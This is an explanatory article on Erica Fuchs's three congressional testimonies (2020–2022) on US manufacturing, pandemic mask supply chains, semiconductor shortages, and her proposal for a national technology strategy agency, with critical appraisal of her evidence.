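# Erica Fuchs's congressional testimony on US technology competitiveness and innovation policy

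## The bills before Congress and the July 2020 hearing on pandemic supply chains

Erica Fuchs, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, testified to three congressional panels about American manufacturing and technology policy between July 2020 and March 2022. Over the three hearings, she argued that more money for research would not by itself secure the country's technological strength. She said the government also had to know who could make what, at home and abroad, and needed a body to analyse critical technologies across federal agencies' separate missions. Critical technologies are those essential to long-term security, prosperity or, in Fuchs's usage, social well-being.

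Fuchs studies how firms bring new technologies into production and what happens when they move that production overseas. In her statement for the second hearing, Fuchs (2021) wrote that her "research laboratory" is often a factory floor.

Each witness at a congressional hearing submits a written statement, which can run to many pages and cite research, and then gives an oral summary, usually of about five minutes, before members ask questions. The statements have no legal force, but they can give members and their staff ideas for the bills they write.

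During these years Congress was working towards the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The process began in May 2020, when a bipartisan group led in the Senate by Chuck Schumer and Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act. It proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research in American universities. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2021, and the Senate folded it into a much larger package, the US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which it passed on 8 June 2021.

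In March 2021 the leaders of the House science committee introduced the NSF for the Future Act, which also included a new directorate for the agency. The House passed the bill that June, and in February 2022 it passed the America COMPETES Act, its broader counterpart to USICA. The two chambers could not settle all their differences, so in late July 2022 Congress passed a narrower bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, which combined money for chip manufacturing with plans for federal research. President Biden signed it on 9 August.

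### The mask maker and its elastic

Fuchs's first hearing, on 23 July 2020, was about the lessons of COVID-19 for US supply chains rather than any of these bills. The House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade, which handles tariffs and trade agreements, held it by video link. Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Vern Buchanan of Florida was its senior Republican. The supply of protective equipment for health workers was still a worry six months after the virus reached the United States, as McMullan (2020) noted the next day in *Reshoring Medical Supply Chains Isn't Going to be Easy*.

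Before the pandemic, the United States imported about 85% of its surgical masks. In 2019, American suppliers made about 17 million masks a month for a market of between 108 and 140 million, according to *National and Sub-National Policy for Domestic Manufacturing Flexibility*, an unfinished draft from Fuchs's research group by Kalathil, Amaral and colleagues.

Fuchs told the subcommittee about a medium-sized American medical supply company that tried to fill part of this gap. Shortly before the pandemic, the company had imported machines from China that could make 9 million masks a month, about half the monthly output of all American suppliers in 2019. It planned to provide the masks at cost until the pandemic ended, and its colleagues in China helped it get the machines running. But it could not obtain several of the materials it needed, so it could not run at capacity.

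The worst bottleneck was the elastic for the ear loops, although public attention at the time was on melt-blown polymer, the material in the body of the mask, which is technically hard to make. The elastic had to be latex-free, with a precise width and stretch, and it had to arrive in bags for the automated machines to work with it. The company eventually found an American supplier, but that supplier could not make enough for 9 million masks and delivered its elastic on spools. For an extended period, workers had to unwind the spools by hand, which slowed production.

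Neither of the usual remedies, stockpiling and reshoring (bringing production back from abroad), would have dealt with this well. A national stockpile of masks would have given hospitals some time, but it would not have got the company's machines up to speed. A stockpile of elastic would have helped only if somebody had known in advance to store latex-free elastic of the right width and stretch, packed in bags. Reshoring seems a better fit, but the United States already had a firm making suitable elastic, and the problem was the quantity and the packaging.

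Fuchs therefore drew a lesson about firms' ability to pivot, or switch to making a different product, rather than about elastic. The company could have made more masks if its elastic supplier had been able to expand quickly and change how it packed its product, but the next crisis will probably involve a shortage of some other product. Kalathil and colleagues argue that a government that relies on stockpiles or protected domestic producers may secure the wrong goods. They note that the American market also ran short of semiconductors and baby formula after 2020, and that stockpiles and existing capacity were insufficient in both cases. Firms that can change what they make are useful in a wider range of emergencies, including ones nobody planned for.

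Even a fast pivot takes weeks, and hospitals need masks in the meantime. Pivoting can therefore reduce the stockpile a country needs, but it probably cannot eliminate that need. The draft lists the right mix of stockpiling and pivoting for each product as an open question.

### Finding the mask makers

A government that wants firms to pivot has to know which firms exist and what they can do. Fuchs and three Carnegie Mellon colleagues, Valerie Karplus, Nikhil Kalathil and Granger Morgan, tried to find out how much of this the government didn't know about mask production. In September 2020 they took an early version of the work to the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates trade questions. A fuller account, *To Respond to the Pandemic, the Government Needs Better Data*, appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology* that December and described the government as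 "flying blind".

The official figures were good but slow to appear. The Economic Census covers every manufacturing plant in the country, more than 250,000 in all, but the Census Bureau runs it only every five years, and summary results for 2017 came out in the autumn of 2020. The Annual Survey of Manufactures is more frequent, but it covers about 45,000 plants and over-represents the largest, and the bureau published the 2018 edition in April 2020. Neither could show which manufacturers had started making masks in March 2020. The White House and the trade commission could question companies directly, but they were poorly equipped to do so often or on a large scale.

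The bureau was capable of collecting data faster. In *Inadequate Data on Manufacturers of Critical Medical Supplies Weakens U.S. Capabilities*, Fuchs, Karplus and colleagues (2020) pointed to its Small Business Pulse Survey, which ran weekly for nine weeks from late April 2020 and asked whether firms had pivoted. But the survey was voluntary and focused on the financial health of small businesses, so it did not measure factories' production capacity.

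The group turned instead to Thomasnet, an online directory where North American manufacturers list their products for business buyers. Economists had long used its printed predecessor to trace firms entering and leaving an industry. Each week a program copied the relevant listings and sorted them by the words firms used to describe themselves. It classed firms as makers of standard hospital-grade masks or respirators if their listings mentioned N95 (a close-fitting mask that filters out fine particles), NIOSH (the federal institute that certifies N95s), ASTM or another recognised standard or regulator. It put firms that used looser terms, such as "surgical", "dust mask" or "3-ply", into a wider group of possible makers. For fabrics, it searched for words such as "meltblown".

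The researchers then checked the strictest group by hand. They read company websites and financial filings, consulted a commercial business database, and telephoned, emailed and interviewed firms to learn whether they made the product in the United States. The counts in mid-November 2020 were as follows.

| Product | Firms describing themselves as makers of the standard product | Confirmed as making it in the US |
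|---|---|---|
| Masks and respirators | 185 | 44 |
| Non-woven fabrics for masks | 17 | 7 |
| Latex-free elastic | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 208 | 56 |

The wider group included another 250 firms, almost all in masks and respirators. Some may already have been making hospital-grade products, some may have been trying and failing, and others might have switched to making them with some help. The researchers could not tell which were which without further work.

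Early in the pandemic, the White House based its estimates of national capacity on five large producers, including 3M and Honeywell. Only three of the 44 confirmed mask and respirator makers were among those five. Fuchs and colleagues concluded that the government had overlooked substantial capacity, much of it perhaps in small and medium-sized firms.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The 44 is a count of firms, and the group found capacity figures for only eight, so the other 36 might together have made many masks or few. The number of confirmed makers had also been rising since the group's records began at the end of May, and some of those counted in November may not have been making masks when the White House drew up its estimates. If only three of the five big producers were among the 44, the search missed or could not confirm two of the best-known makers. It is still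 useful to know that the official estimates left out dozens of domestic makers and that a small university team could find them within months.

The method has other weaknesses, several of which the researchers raised themselves. Firms write their own Thomasnet entries, which appear online immediately, and it is unclear how often the site verifies them or for what purpose. A listing may cite a standard that the product does not meet. A company's listed address may also differ from its factory's, and the researchers could determine exact plant locations for only 32 of the 56 firms.

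A simple yes or no on whether a company was a domestic manufacturer would mislead an official in two cases. Fulflex, an elastic maker in Brattleboro, Vermont, counted as domestic, although most of its production took place in Singapore and India and its American lines had much longer lead times. The Moore Company's textile group did not count, because its main factories were in El Salvador. But it could use a network of American contract manufacturers to make goods that met the Defense Department's domestic-preference rules, and it may have been well placed to expand in the United States.

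This work led to a specific request that Congress direct the Department of Commerce to devise a way to track medical manufacturing during the emergency, by collecting both what each firm could make and what it actually made. The elastic story shows why both figures matter. A company with machines for 9 million masks and a much smaller output has run into some obstacle, and officials can use the gap to decide which firms to call. Under the proposal, the department could also add questions as it learned more, such as why firms were falling short or where their materials came from. It would post the combined results on a public dashboard so that other firms could see which inputs were scarce.

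The researchers left Commerce several options for collecting the data. It could use the Census Bureau, buy data from online marketplaces, work with universities and technology companies, or rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already ran a programme to help smaller manufacturers. They insisted that the collection stop when the pandemic ended, to avoid continued spending once the need was no longer as great, and that those in charge record what they had learned for use in later crises.

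The request was more modest than the cross-agency analytics programme Fuchs proposed to the Senate in 2022, but the larger idea was already under discussion. Fuchs was co-chairing a study of American leadership in science and innovation for the National Academies, which advise the government on scientific questions. At the study's first session, officials from two parts of the Defense Department, including its advanced research agency, DARPA, said they had no way to assess where the United States stood against other countries in technologies critical to national security. The article in Issues in Science and Technology suggested that machine learning and new kinds of data might eventually help with that harder problem too.

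### Reshoring, stockpiles and pivots

Other witnesses at the July hearing started from the loss of American industry. Kim Glas, head of the National Council of Textile Organizations, represented firms that had switched to making protective equipment. In testimony that Textile World reported in *NCTO President And CEO Kim Glas Testifies At House Ways And Means* (2020), Glas praised their efforts but warned that a permanent domestic industry would appear only if the government helped manufacturers survive the economic crisis and gave them reason to invest for the long term. In a written statement published by the Hudson Institute (2020), a conservative think tank, Thomas Duesterberg argued that the pandemic had sped up existing trends, and that the growth of Chinese manufacturing, with what Duesterberg called its mercantilist challenge to world trade, had been taking jobs and industrial leadership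 from the United States for decades.

Fuchs's position is compatible with much of this, since a country that has lost most of its textile makers has fewer firms that could switch to making masks. But Glas wanted protective equipment made in the United States permanently, while Fuchs wanted a manufacturing base that could switch to making it when needed and to making something else the next time. That does not require a standing domestic industry for every critical product.

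Members of the subcommittee seem to have leaned towards spreading supply among friendly countries, judging by complaints from those who wanted more production brought home. Kenneth Rapoza, an analyst at the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic production, wrote that everyone at the hearing wanted to move some critical supply out of China. But Rapoza saw no recognition that bringing the work home would also help an economy in crisis, and thought Congress could depend only on a domestic supply chain.

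The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued nearly the reverse, that open trade makes a country more resilient, partly because foreign supply cushions shocks at home. It recommends signing trade agreements with allies that specialise in medical goods, abolishing rules that restrict government stockpiles to domestic products, and permanently scrapping the regulations that the government suspended during the pandemic to speed up production. Fuchs's group similarly wanted quicker approval for new producers, but it saw a much larger role for government in finding and helping them.

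The best evidence on how well pivoting worked comes from the group's later research. *Short-term economic dynamism as a policy tool to address supply shortages* (Kalathil, Morgan and Fuchs, 2024) combined the Thomasnet data with product certifications and 56 interviews to study how American mask production grew. The unfinished draft draws on 154 interviews across the United States, Germany, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, and covers ventilators as well as masks.

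Almost anybody could start making masks. Garbage collectors, pilots and patent lawyers all set up mask or respirator production. But the only newcomers that succeeded in making ventilators had partnered with research centres, doctors or larger firms. Company size also mattered. Honeywell and General Motors used their own engineers or existing suppliers to build mask machines and were fully operational within three weeks, whereas one start-up spent a month of ten-hour days figuring out a machine it had bought through the Chinese marketplace Alibaba.

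That start-up's dependence on China was fairly typical. Most of the smaller mask makers in the sample depended on China for their machines, and most of the smaller ventilator makers ended up depending on it for components. This complicates the case for pivoting, because a firm that needs Chinese equipment before it can change products is exposed to much the same disruption as an importer of masks, though a little further back in the supply chain. Advocates of reshoring could fairly say that this supports their position.

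Government help had mixed results. Smaller firms did best where officials already knew what local manufacturers could do and added to the firms' own investment, as in Alabama and Missouri. In New York and Portugal, firms that relied on public money to get started lost months waiting for it. According to the draft, these may simply have been weaker firms, so the comparison does not show that better support would have saved them. But the comparison is consistent with Fuchs's argument that governments need to understand firms before making policy for them.

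The largest difficulty came after the emergency eased. In June 2021, Michigan Public's *U.S. Companies Shifted To Make N95 Respirators During COVID. Now, They're Struggling* reported that some of the manufacturers that had started making masks the year before could not sell them. Someone who wants a permanent industry, as Glas did, would see this as a clear failure. On Fuchs's view, it matters less if a firm stops making masks after the shortage, because leaving is part of being flexible. But Kalathil and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that pivots and then finds no adequate market may not pivot again. They suggest that governments guarantee some demand, either through purchasing contracts or by requiring people to wear a particular kind of mask, as Germany did.

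## The June 2021 House hearing on regional innovation and technology strategy

Fuchs's second hearing took place on 9 June 2021, the day after the Senate passed USICA. The House science committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology held the hearing, "Building Regional Innovation Economies", by video link. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Michael Waltz of Florida was its senior Republican.

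Members wanted to know how the federal government could help more places share in high-technology growth. Stevens said that earnings in the top ten metropolitan areas had grown 57% more than elsewhere between 1980 and 2016, according to the published transcript, *Building Regional Innovation Economies* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023). President Biden had proposed $20 billion for at least ten regional innovation hubs. The money would go through the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a Commerce Department agency that makes grants to regions and usually had about $300 million a year. The Senate had just approved its own hubs programme. Another witness was Dan Berglund, the head of SSTI, a non-profit that works with states on innovation. According to SSTI's account of the hearing, he thought the Senate's version could support dozens of hubs and asked the House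 to consider it seriously.

Fuchs also wanted more research money, spread more evenly, but she doubted that this alone would bring jobs to the places that received it. In her written statement, Fuchs (2021) argued that people in the debate confused innovation with job creation and overlooked how much technologies differ in their effects. She wanted the government to look for the investments that could improve security, prosperity and jobs together. She added that much science funding, perhaps most of it, should have no strategic aim.

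### Products that only the United States can make

Her first recommendation was to concentrate on products that only the United States can make and that the whole world wants. She thought this should come before bringing home the production of existing commodity goods.

The main evidence came from a 2010 study of optoelectronics, the devices that convert electrical signals into light and back in communications networks. Fuchs and Randolph Kirchain found that firms could cut costs in the short term by making older designs offshore, but could make the next generation of products only in the United States and Europe. A firm that moved abroad therefore had less reason and less ability to develop the newer devices, which had possible military uses and might eventually have opened larger markets. Moving could be sensible for each firm even as the country lost a technology it would later want.

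Fuchs's later work with Christophe Combemale suggests why the newer products were hard to move. When a manufacturing process is young, engineers are still working out the science behind it and have to work back and forth with operators on the factory floor. Some of the operators' skill is closer to what the researchers called "sorcery" than to anything in a manual. If so, the home country's advantage is probably temporary, because production becomes easier to relocate once engineers have standardised it. A country following her advice would therefore have to keep producing new generations of technology. It isn't possible to tell from one industry how many others work this way.

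Lithium-ion batteries accounted for about half of world demand for cobalt, and more than 60% of mined cobalt came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fuchs thought a country that led in recycling batteries or making them without cobalt might escape its dependence on Congolese cobalt and change prices and the location of production worldwide. She said this part of her research was at an early stage.

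The same recommendation rested on a claim about jobs. Economists had found that automation and digitisation tend to increase demand for high and low skills and reduce demand for those in the middle. Combemale, Fuchs and two colleagues looked separately at automation and at parts consolidation, in which a manufacturer replaces several parts with a single piece. Chipmakers do this when they put more components on a chip, and General Electric did it when it used 3D printing to cut the number of parts in an engine. They found that automation shifted the skills required of shop-floor operators towards the high and low ends and moved some of the harder tasks away from operators, while consolidation required more mid-level skills from workers with a high-school education.

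The findings are good evidence that not all new technology is bad for such workers. They are weaker evidence that consolidation will help these workers overall, because they cover the skills each job needs and not the number of jobs. Consolidating parts also removes some assembly work.

### The next computing device

Semiconductors were Fuchs's main example of how easily a government could spend money on the wrong problem. For about four decades, chipmakers had packed ever more transistors onto silicon chips, a trend known as Moore's Law, and computing had become steadily cheaper. She wrote that physical limits had now stopped this. Current processors were essential to national security, but they were commodity products, and engineers could make them more secure in several ways, even when they were made in a foreign factory. The country that found the next kind of computing device would have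 a much larger economic and military advantage.

Fuchs discussed AI mainly as part of this argument. She wrote that better software and new arrangements of existing hardware were still bringing gains, but that within a decade both computing hardware and planned advances in AI would require a beyond-CMOS device, a successor to the current silicon transistor. She did not expect that successor to be a quantum computer for the vast majority of applications.

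Inventing the device would take advances in basic physics. Turning it into a product would take a national foundry, a chip factory where researchers could test rival devices with the chip designs and software each would need. In her 2021 *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, *What a National Technology Strategy Is*, Fuchs estimated that even a prototyping foundry would probably cost more than $1 billion. She thought a prize or contest would work badly because no single inventor could coordinate changes to devices, software and equipment.

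Gwen Moore, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked what Fuchs would say to people who thought a country in deficit couldn't afford to invest. Fuchs answered that without investment the country would not have the revenue to get out of the deficit. Drawing on industry archives, she then said the country was spending an order of magnitude less on the beyond-CMOS problem than it had once spent on equipment upgrades only one to three years away.

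She gave no dollar figures for that comparison. To support the point about revenue, she said that Moore's Law had accounted for half of economic growth in the 1990s, in the United States and worldwide. That shows how valuable progress in computing has been, but not that a new programme would raise enough tax to pay for itself, especially when nobody knows which device will work.

The decade in her hardware prediction runs to about 2031, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. But AI has kept improving quickly on silicon CMOS chips since she testified, so a new device looks less urgent for AI than she suggested.

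### Learning to manufacture by building infrastructure

In an opening statement after Stevens's, Waltz warned about the science and technology parks that the United States funded in the 1980s. Many never attracted the companies they needed, and Waltz said the buildings "were impressive, but they were empty".

Fuchs told a similar story in her written statement. While studying a research programme run by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry-led partnership that funds university work, she toured a Midwestern university's new business incubator. It was largely empty and contained nothing from the programme, which was looking for a beyond-CMOS device. She considered the programme excellent but thought its researchers would be lucky to have anything ready to manufacture within ten years. Even then, she thought production would probably go to a place that already had chip plants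 and experienced workers, such as Arizona, Texas or upstate New York.

Fuchs also told the story of Hassan Khan, a former doctoral student of hers who had earlier helped a Silicon Valley solar company open a factory in Mississippi. Khan repeatedly had to fly silicon wafers to Canada because nobody nearby could do the fabrication. The company received thousands of job applications but struggled to find suitable operators and hired people trained in China. Its equipment came from Italy, Germany and Japan. The company eventually failed against Chinese competition, and the state lost money.

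Her second recommendation was meant to repair this weakness by building what she called the infrastructure of the future: broadband, resilient electric grids, intelligent transport systems, chip foundries and the data systems that connect them. Government orders would give firms a reason to hire and expand, and workers would learn skills on the job that they could apply in manufacturing. For example, someone who installs and manages sensors in a road or bridge learns skills that are useful in a modern factory. In her essay she argued that this would create jobs in poorer areas sooner than regional research hubs, which would take decades. She also argued that it could rebuild American manufacturing if the government bought the materials and equipment domestically.

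Her best evidence came from the pandemic, when firms with backgrounds in construction and waste management started making masks. But Fuchs also wrote that small and medium-sized firms struggled to start and expand mask production, partly because they lacked information and faced high certification costs. The Mississippi plant needed wafer fabrication, specialised tools and operators who knew the process. A foundry might have supplied some of these, but laying broadband cable would not have. Fuchs acknowledged that researchers still had to map which skills carry over between industries, and her case depends heavily on what they find.

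Fuchs cited 2019 work by Valerie Ramey and Andrew Garin that questioned the short-term benefits of infrastructure spending. Garin's study dealt specifically with construction as a way to create local employment. She replied that such studies leave out infrastructure's value as a base for later innovation. That may be right, but it concerns the long run and doesn't support the claim that jobs would come quickly. She also said that she had emphasised infrastructure partly because the approach was new, and that existing federal programmes for manufacturers would still be important.

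Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, raised the problem of distance. He and a brother had founded a theatre-lighting company that employed about 1,500 people around Madison, Wisconsin. It did its research near the university and much of its assembly in cheaper rural towns nearby, an arrangement that worked only within commuting distance. Fuchs answered that the government should use its purchasing to build advanced infrastructure in all rural areas, which would create jobs and rebuild skills. This might well help remote counties, but it wouldn't solve the problem of distance.

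### Data and an agency to use it

Third, Fuchs recommended better data and analysis, so that officials could see what a technology investment would do before they made it. She cited her group's search for mask makers as an example of what was possible. Colleagues at Carnegie Mellon were combining computer analysis of patents with census data to assess the country's capabilities in AI, and others were measuring the skills that new technologies would require.

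These recommendations were close to Fuchs's own interests, since she was asking the government to pay for more of the kind of work she did herself. According to her *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, she led a university project on critical technologies and supply chains with an internal award of $1.32 million. Her involvement also meant she knew what such work could deliver.

The government had tried to do some of this before. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and between 1989 and 1999 federal agencies contributed to a report on critical technologies every two years. A research institute at RAND, a policy research organisation, also advised on these questions from 1991 to 2003. Fuchs found that the efforts to identify critical technologies had no systematic way of comparing the United States with its rivals, and that their findings had little connection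 to what agencies then did.

Her fourth recommendation, which addressed the second fault, was to create a "nimble entity" with national technology strategy as its mission. In her essay she called it the National Technology Strategy Agency. It would put analysts and people with money to spend in the same organisation.

Fuchs proposed that the agency have 100 analysts and 100 programme managers, with $3 billion a year for projects and $500 million for running costs. That would make it about as large as the Defense Department's DARPA, which had a budget of $3.5 billion. The analysts would study the options, and the programme managers would fund projects and persuade other agencies to join them. Between 65% and 75% of the analysts would have doctorates in technical fields, and the rest would be social scientists and historians. The programme managers would serve for limited periods and could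 include diplomats or union leaders as well as engineers.

Fuchs thought the country needed such an agency because existing ones each pursue a single mission. She made the argument in *Why We Need an Agency for National Technology Strategy*, a reply to the economist Mariana Mazzucato in *Boston Review*. Mazzucato and colleagues wanted governments to organise industrial policy around ambitious missions. Fuchs answered that American science agencies already had plenty of missions but no strategy across them, so every agency could do its own job perfectly and the country could still do badly overall. In their *Final Response*, Mazzucato and co-authors counted Fuchs among the critics who found their essay too abstract, and defended the general case as one they still had to win outside the United States.

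In her essay, Fuchs used chip policy to show how the aims interact. A government concerned only with security and defence costs might fund better chip security, factories in allied countries and research on the next device. If it cared equally about jobs, it might also subsidise factories at home. Adding equity could lead it to place those factories in poorer areas and train local workers. Each addition might make the policy more expensive or slower, and the analysts' job would be to show legislators these trade-offs.

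In her oral statement Fuchs also called this body a "new directorate", which could be confused with the technology directorate that Congress was then considering for the NSF. The NSF directorate would sit inside one research agency, whereas Fuchs's would work with the departments of defence, energy, labour and others, and would draw on all their aims.

Her written statement commented directly on the NSF plan only once, together with the proposals for the EDA. She thought both had "promising components" but would probably not achieve everything legislators wanted if regional research, infrastructure and economic development remained uncoordinated and without proper analysis. In her essay, she described the NSF as valuable because it spreads money and knowledge widely among universities and had supported the networks that helped turn DARPA's early work into a commercial internet.

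After Fuchs's statement, Stevens said she hoped the White House had Fuchs "on speed dial too". She later wanted to discuss supply chains with Fuchs but ran out of time. No member asked about the proposed entity itself. Waltz, who was preparing a bill for a national science and technology strategy, came closest when he asked Fuchs to expand on her claim that research funding alone would not be enough.

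That claim had support elsewhere. Alic (2020), in *Endless Industrial Policy*, called science funding by itself a weak lever for guiding the economy. A contributor to *More Industrial Policy* (2021), in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compared science spending without industrial capacity to "pushing on a string".

### Picking winners and other objections

Fuchs told Waltz that she wanted the government to choose the right goals and was not arguing for "choosing technology winners". She had reason to be careful because, according to an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School (2025), market-minded economists had for decades dismissed industrial policy as inefficient and prone to abuse.

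Her model was DARPA, which she had studied in detail. Its programme managers stay in constant contact with researchers, match new ideas to military needs, and fund competing teams to work on the same problem. For computing, this would mean funding several beyond-CMOS devices without deciding in advance which was best, and refusing to support established firms simply because they were established.

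This answers part of the objection, because an official who funds rival solutions is less likely to waste everything on one bad guess. But choosing the problem still favours some firms and technologies over others, as her preference for new devices over today's commodity chips shows, and the managers would also be betting on particular people.

The comparison with DARPA is weakest on aims. DARPA serves one department, whose needs its managers can learn. The agency Fuchs proposed would have to weigh a gain in security against a loss in jobs or clean air, and she wrote that she knew of no research that measured such trade-offs across the full range of national objectives. The agency would therefore have to spend money while still developing the methods meant to guide that spending, which is perhaps a reason to start with the analysts.

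Others had doubted that Congress would create such a body. In *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Forum* (2009), a critic of an earlier proposal for a national innovation foundation warned against adding "yet another box" to the government's organisation chart. The critic wrote that creating a new agency takes years, often fails and always meets strong opposition in Congress, and that moving existing programmes into it causes further trouble. Fuchs's design avoids the last problem because it would leave every existing agency as it was. She also thought the agency could become popular if it raised employment and living standards, but Congress would have to approve it first.

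It is also unclear whether the other agencies would cooperate. *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how joint committees tend to settle on compromises that suit each member and weaken the original purpose. Fuchs agreed that coordination from the top was a mistake, and defended duplication between agencies as a strength. She wanted her agency to attract partners by putting up some of the money, as the Semiconductor Research Corporation had done. But that corporation brought together organisations that already wanted better chips, while the Energy and Labor departments may want different things from a new battery plant.

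Other proposals at the time handled this differently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in April that the White House's policy councils were not fully equipped to create and carry out a technology strategy, though CNAS (2021) left the exact design to the country's leaders. In July it recommended strengthening the Commerce Department to help run such a strategy. Another plan, which the Benton Institute summarised in *Why the US Needs a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency*, called for a new agency ideally as large as the NSF. Fuchs wanted her agency to have enough money to matter but too little to act alone, so that it would have to work through the others. The limited budget would reduce the damage from its mistakes, but it would also let a large department ignore it.

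## The March 2022 Senate hearing and the proposed analytics programme

Fuchs testified for the third time on 22 March 2022, before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Both chambers had by then passed their competition bills, USICA and the America COMPETES Act, and were preparing to negotiate a single text. The Banking Committee oversees export controls and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production in an emergency. It titled the hearing "Building a Resilient Economy: Shoring Up Supply". According to the committee's printed record, *Building a resilient economy* (2024), the purpose was to examine how best to support American workers, innovators and investment in domestic manufacturing.

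### Brown, Toomey and the other witnesses

Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chairman, blamed the shortages on companies that had moved production abroad for cheaper labour, and on decades of underinvestment and bad trade and tax policy. In an opening statement, Brown (2022) gave the example of light bulbs. Ohioans had heard that their incandescent plants would close and that Americans would make LED bulbs instead. Now two Ohio factories in the LED supply chain were closing as well, and China made 99% of the bulbs. Brown added that when production moves overseas, shop-floor innovation goes with it.

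Fuchs had found something similar in optoelectronics, but in 2021 she advised looking for the next product that only the United States could make, and LED bulbs, now a commodity, don't fit that description. Brown wanted to make more things of all kinds in America, and saw the pending bill as the way to do it. He pointed to Intel's new chip plant near Columbus, announced that January, which would bring 10,000 jobs. But Intel planned to make advanced chips there, while the cars, trucks and washing machines Brown mentioned mostly use older chips.

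Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the senior Republican, thought the discussion was a distraction from inflation, then at a 40-year high. Toomey (2022) said that federal spending had overstimulated demand, and cited record volumes at the ports. He thought global trade had made the economy less fragile, but he wanted some changes to supply chains, including more automation at ports and an end to tariffs that had made truck chassis scarce.

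Toomey introduced two of the witnesses, Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and Phil Levy, chief economist at the logistics company Flexport. In *Supply Chain Resiliency, Demand, and Inflation* (2022), Levy described a period of extraordinary shocks and unprecedented policy responses in which sea and air freight had become much more expensive. Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist at the University of Michigan, discussed supply constraints in *Building a Resilient Economy* (2022). William Spriggs, an economist at Howard University, spoke for the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, and discussed fiscal policy in *The Fragility of the US Economy* (2022). He also told senators that the country should renew its commitment to staying ahead in semiconductors, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *U.S. Must Create the Supply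 Chains of Tomorrow*.

Fuchs's evidence doesn't settle the argument about inflation, because heavy spending can raise the prices of thousands of goods at once and a missing part can still stop a production line whatever the government spends. Fuchs again opened with the story of a company that had idle mask machines and couldn't buy ear loops. Toomey's account explains crowded ports better than it explains that shortage.

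She then described three steps towards a resilient economy, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Fuchs gives testimony before Senate Banking Committee* (2022). She said the government needed situational awareness, meaning up-to-date knowledge of who could make what and where the United States stood. It should create new supply chains instead of repairing old ones. It should also rebuild the manufacturing ecosystem by investing in infrastructure, an argument she had made to the House.

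The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which campaigns for domestic production, used her remark about the supply chains of tomorrow as its headline, but told its readers that the way to fix the problem was to bring critical manufacturing back. Fuchs's second step instead relied on changing the technology so that the old dependence mattered less.

### Why carmakers couldn't get chips

The chip shortage was her clearest example. Carmakers cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when sales collapsed, and chip factories gave their capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered sooner than the industry expected, the factories had no capacity left. Makers of medical devices and defence equipment also struggled to get chips.

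These buyers would have been in a weak position even without the pandemic, because together they made up less than a quarter of the chip market and needed many different chips. A phone company can order tens of millions of copies of one design, while a carmaker needs a wide range of controllers, sensors and power chips, often old and cheap ones. A defence contractor may want a few thousand copies of a part that has to work for decades. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to put such customers first, even though a missing chip worth a few dollars can hold up a whole car.

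Their chips also tied them to particular factories. Each factory has its own design rules, such as how narrow a wire can be and how closely two wires can run, and its own library of ready-made circuit blocks tested on its equipment. Designers lay out a chip to fit one factory. To move it to another, they have to redo much of the layout, pay for new photomasks (the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon) and test the result. If the chip controls a car's brakes or a pacemaker, they must also show again that it is safe.

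All this can take a year or more. The buyer therefore can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers, or switch quickly if something goes wrong. In March 2021, for example, a fire at a Renesas plant in Naka, Japan, stopped production for about a month in a part of the plant that made many chips for cars. Carmakers could not simply send the same designs to another factory.

Fuchs wanted the government to fund common design platforms, which are shared chip designs and design rules that would let more than one factory make the same chip. Ten firms might each need a million chips a year for much the same job but use different versions. If they started from a shared design, they could offer a factory something close to a single order for 10 million, with small changes for each firm. They could also go to another factory if the first raised its prices or ran out of capacity. Fuchs expected this to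 make supply more resilient and increase the buyers' combined market power. The platforms would draw on what defence and commercial users had in common but allow for their differences.

There is a reasonable case for public funding, because a firm that paid for a shared platform would bear the whole cost while its competitors got much of the benefit. The Defense Department could pay for one, but a platform designed only for weapons might not attract the commercial orders that would give it bargaining power.

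Platforms would not have created any new factory capacity in 2021, however, and much of the shortage came from a lack of capacity for older kinds of chip. They would have been more useful after a fire or in a dispute affecting a single plant. In the longer run, a large pooled order might persuade a manufacturer to expand. But a chip that several factories can make cannot take full advantage of any one factory's process, so it may be larger or slower. A flaw in a shared design could also affect cars, hospitals and weapons at once. The benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks for some types of chip and not others, and somebody would have to work out which before Congress paid for a platform.

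### Electric vehicles and the choice of aims

The difficulty with chips was that the benefits of one policy would be spread across several agencies. For electric vehicles, the best policy can change when the government considers more than one aim.

If the only aim is to cut carbon emissions, the government should probably get people into electric cars as quickly and cheaply as possible, whoever makes the batteries. In 2022 that would have meant relying heavily on China. This is less attractive for national security. Congolese cobalt mostly went to China for refining, so the United States would be replacing some of its dependence on oil with dependence on a rival's refineries. It might do better to pay more for batteries from allies, or to fund research on batteries without cobalt.

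Fuchs told the senators that, according to her group's work, cobalt-free batteries and high-end communications chips would both provide better jobs for people with a high-school education, which strengthens the case for the research. But a new battery plant in one state does little for workers who lose their jobs at an engine plant in another. A government concerned with equity would also have to consider where new plants are built, who can afford electric cars and whether poorer areas have chargers.

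Fuchs gave cobalt-free batteries as one example of a win-win, an investment that serves several aims at once. They are a less complete solution than this suggests, because the United States would still need to be able to make them. Manufacturers were already selling large numbers of cobalt-free lithium iron phosphate batteries in 2022, and nearly all of them came from China.

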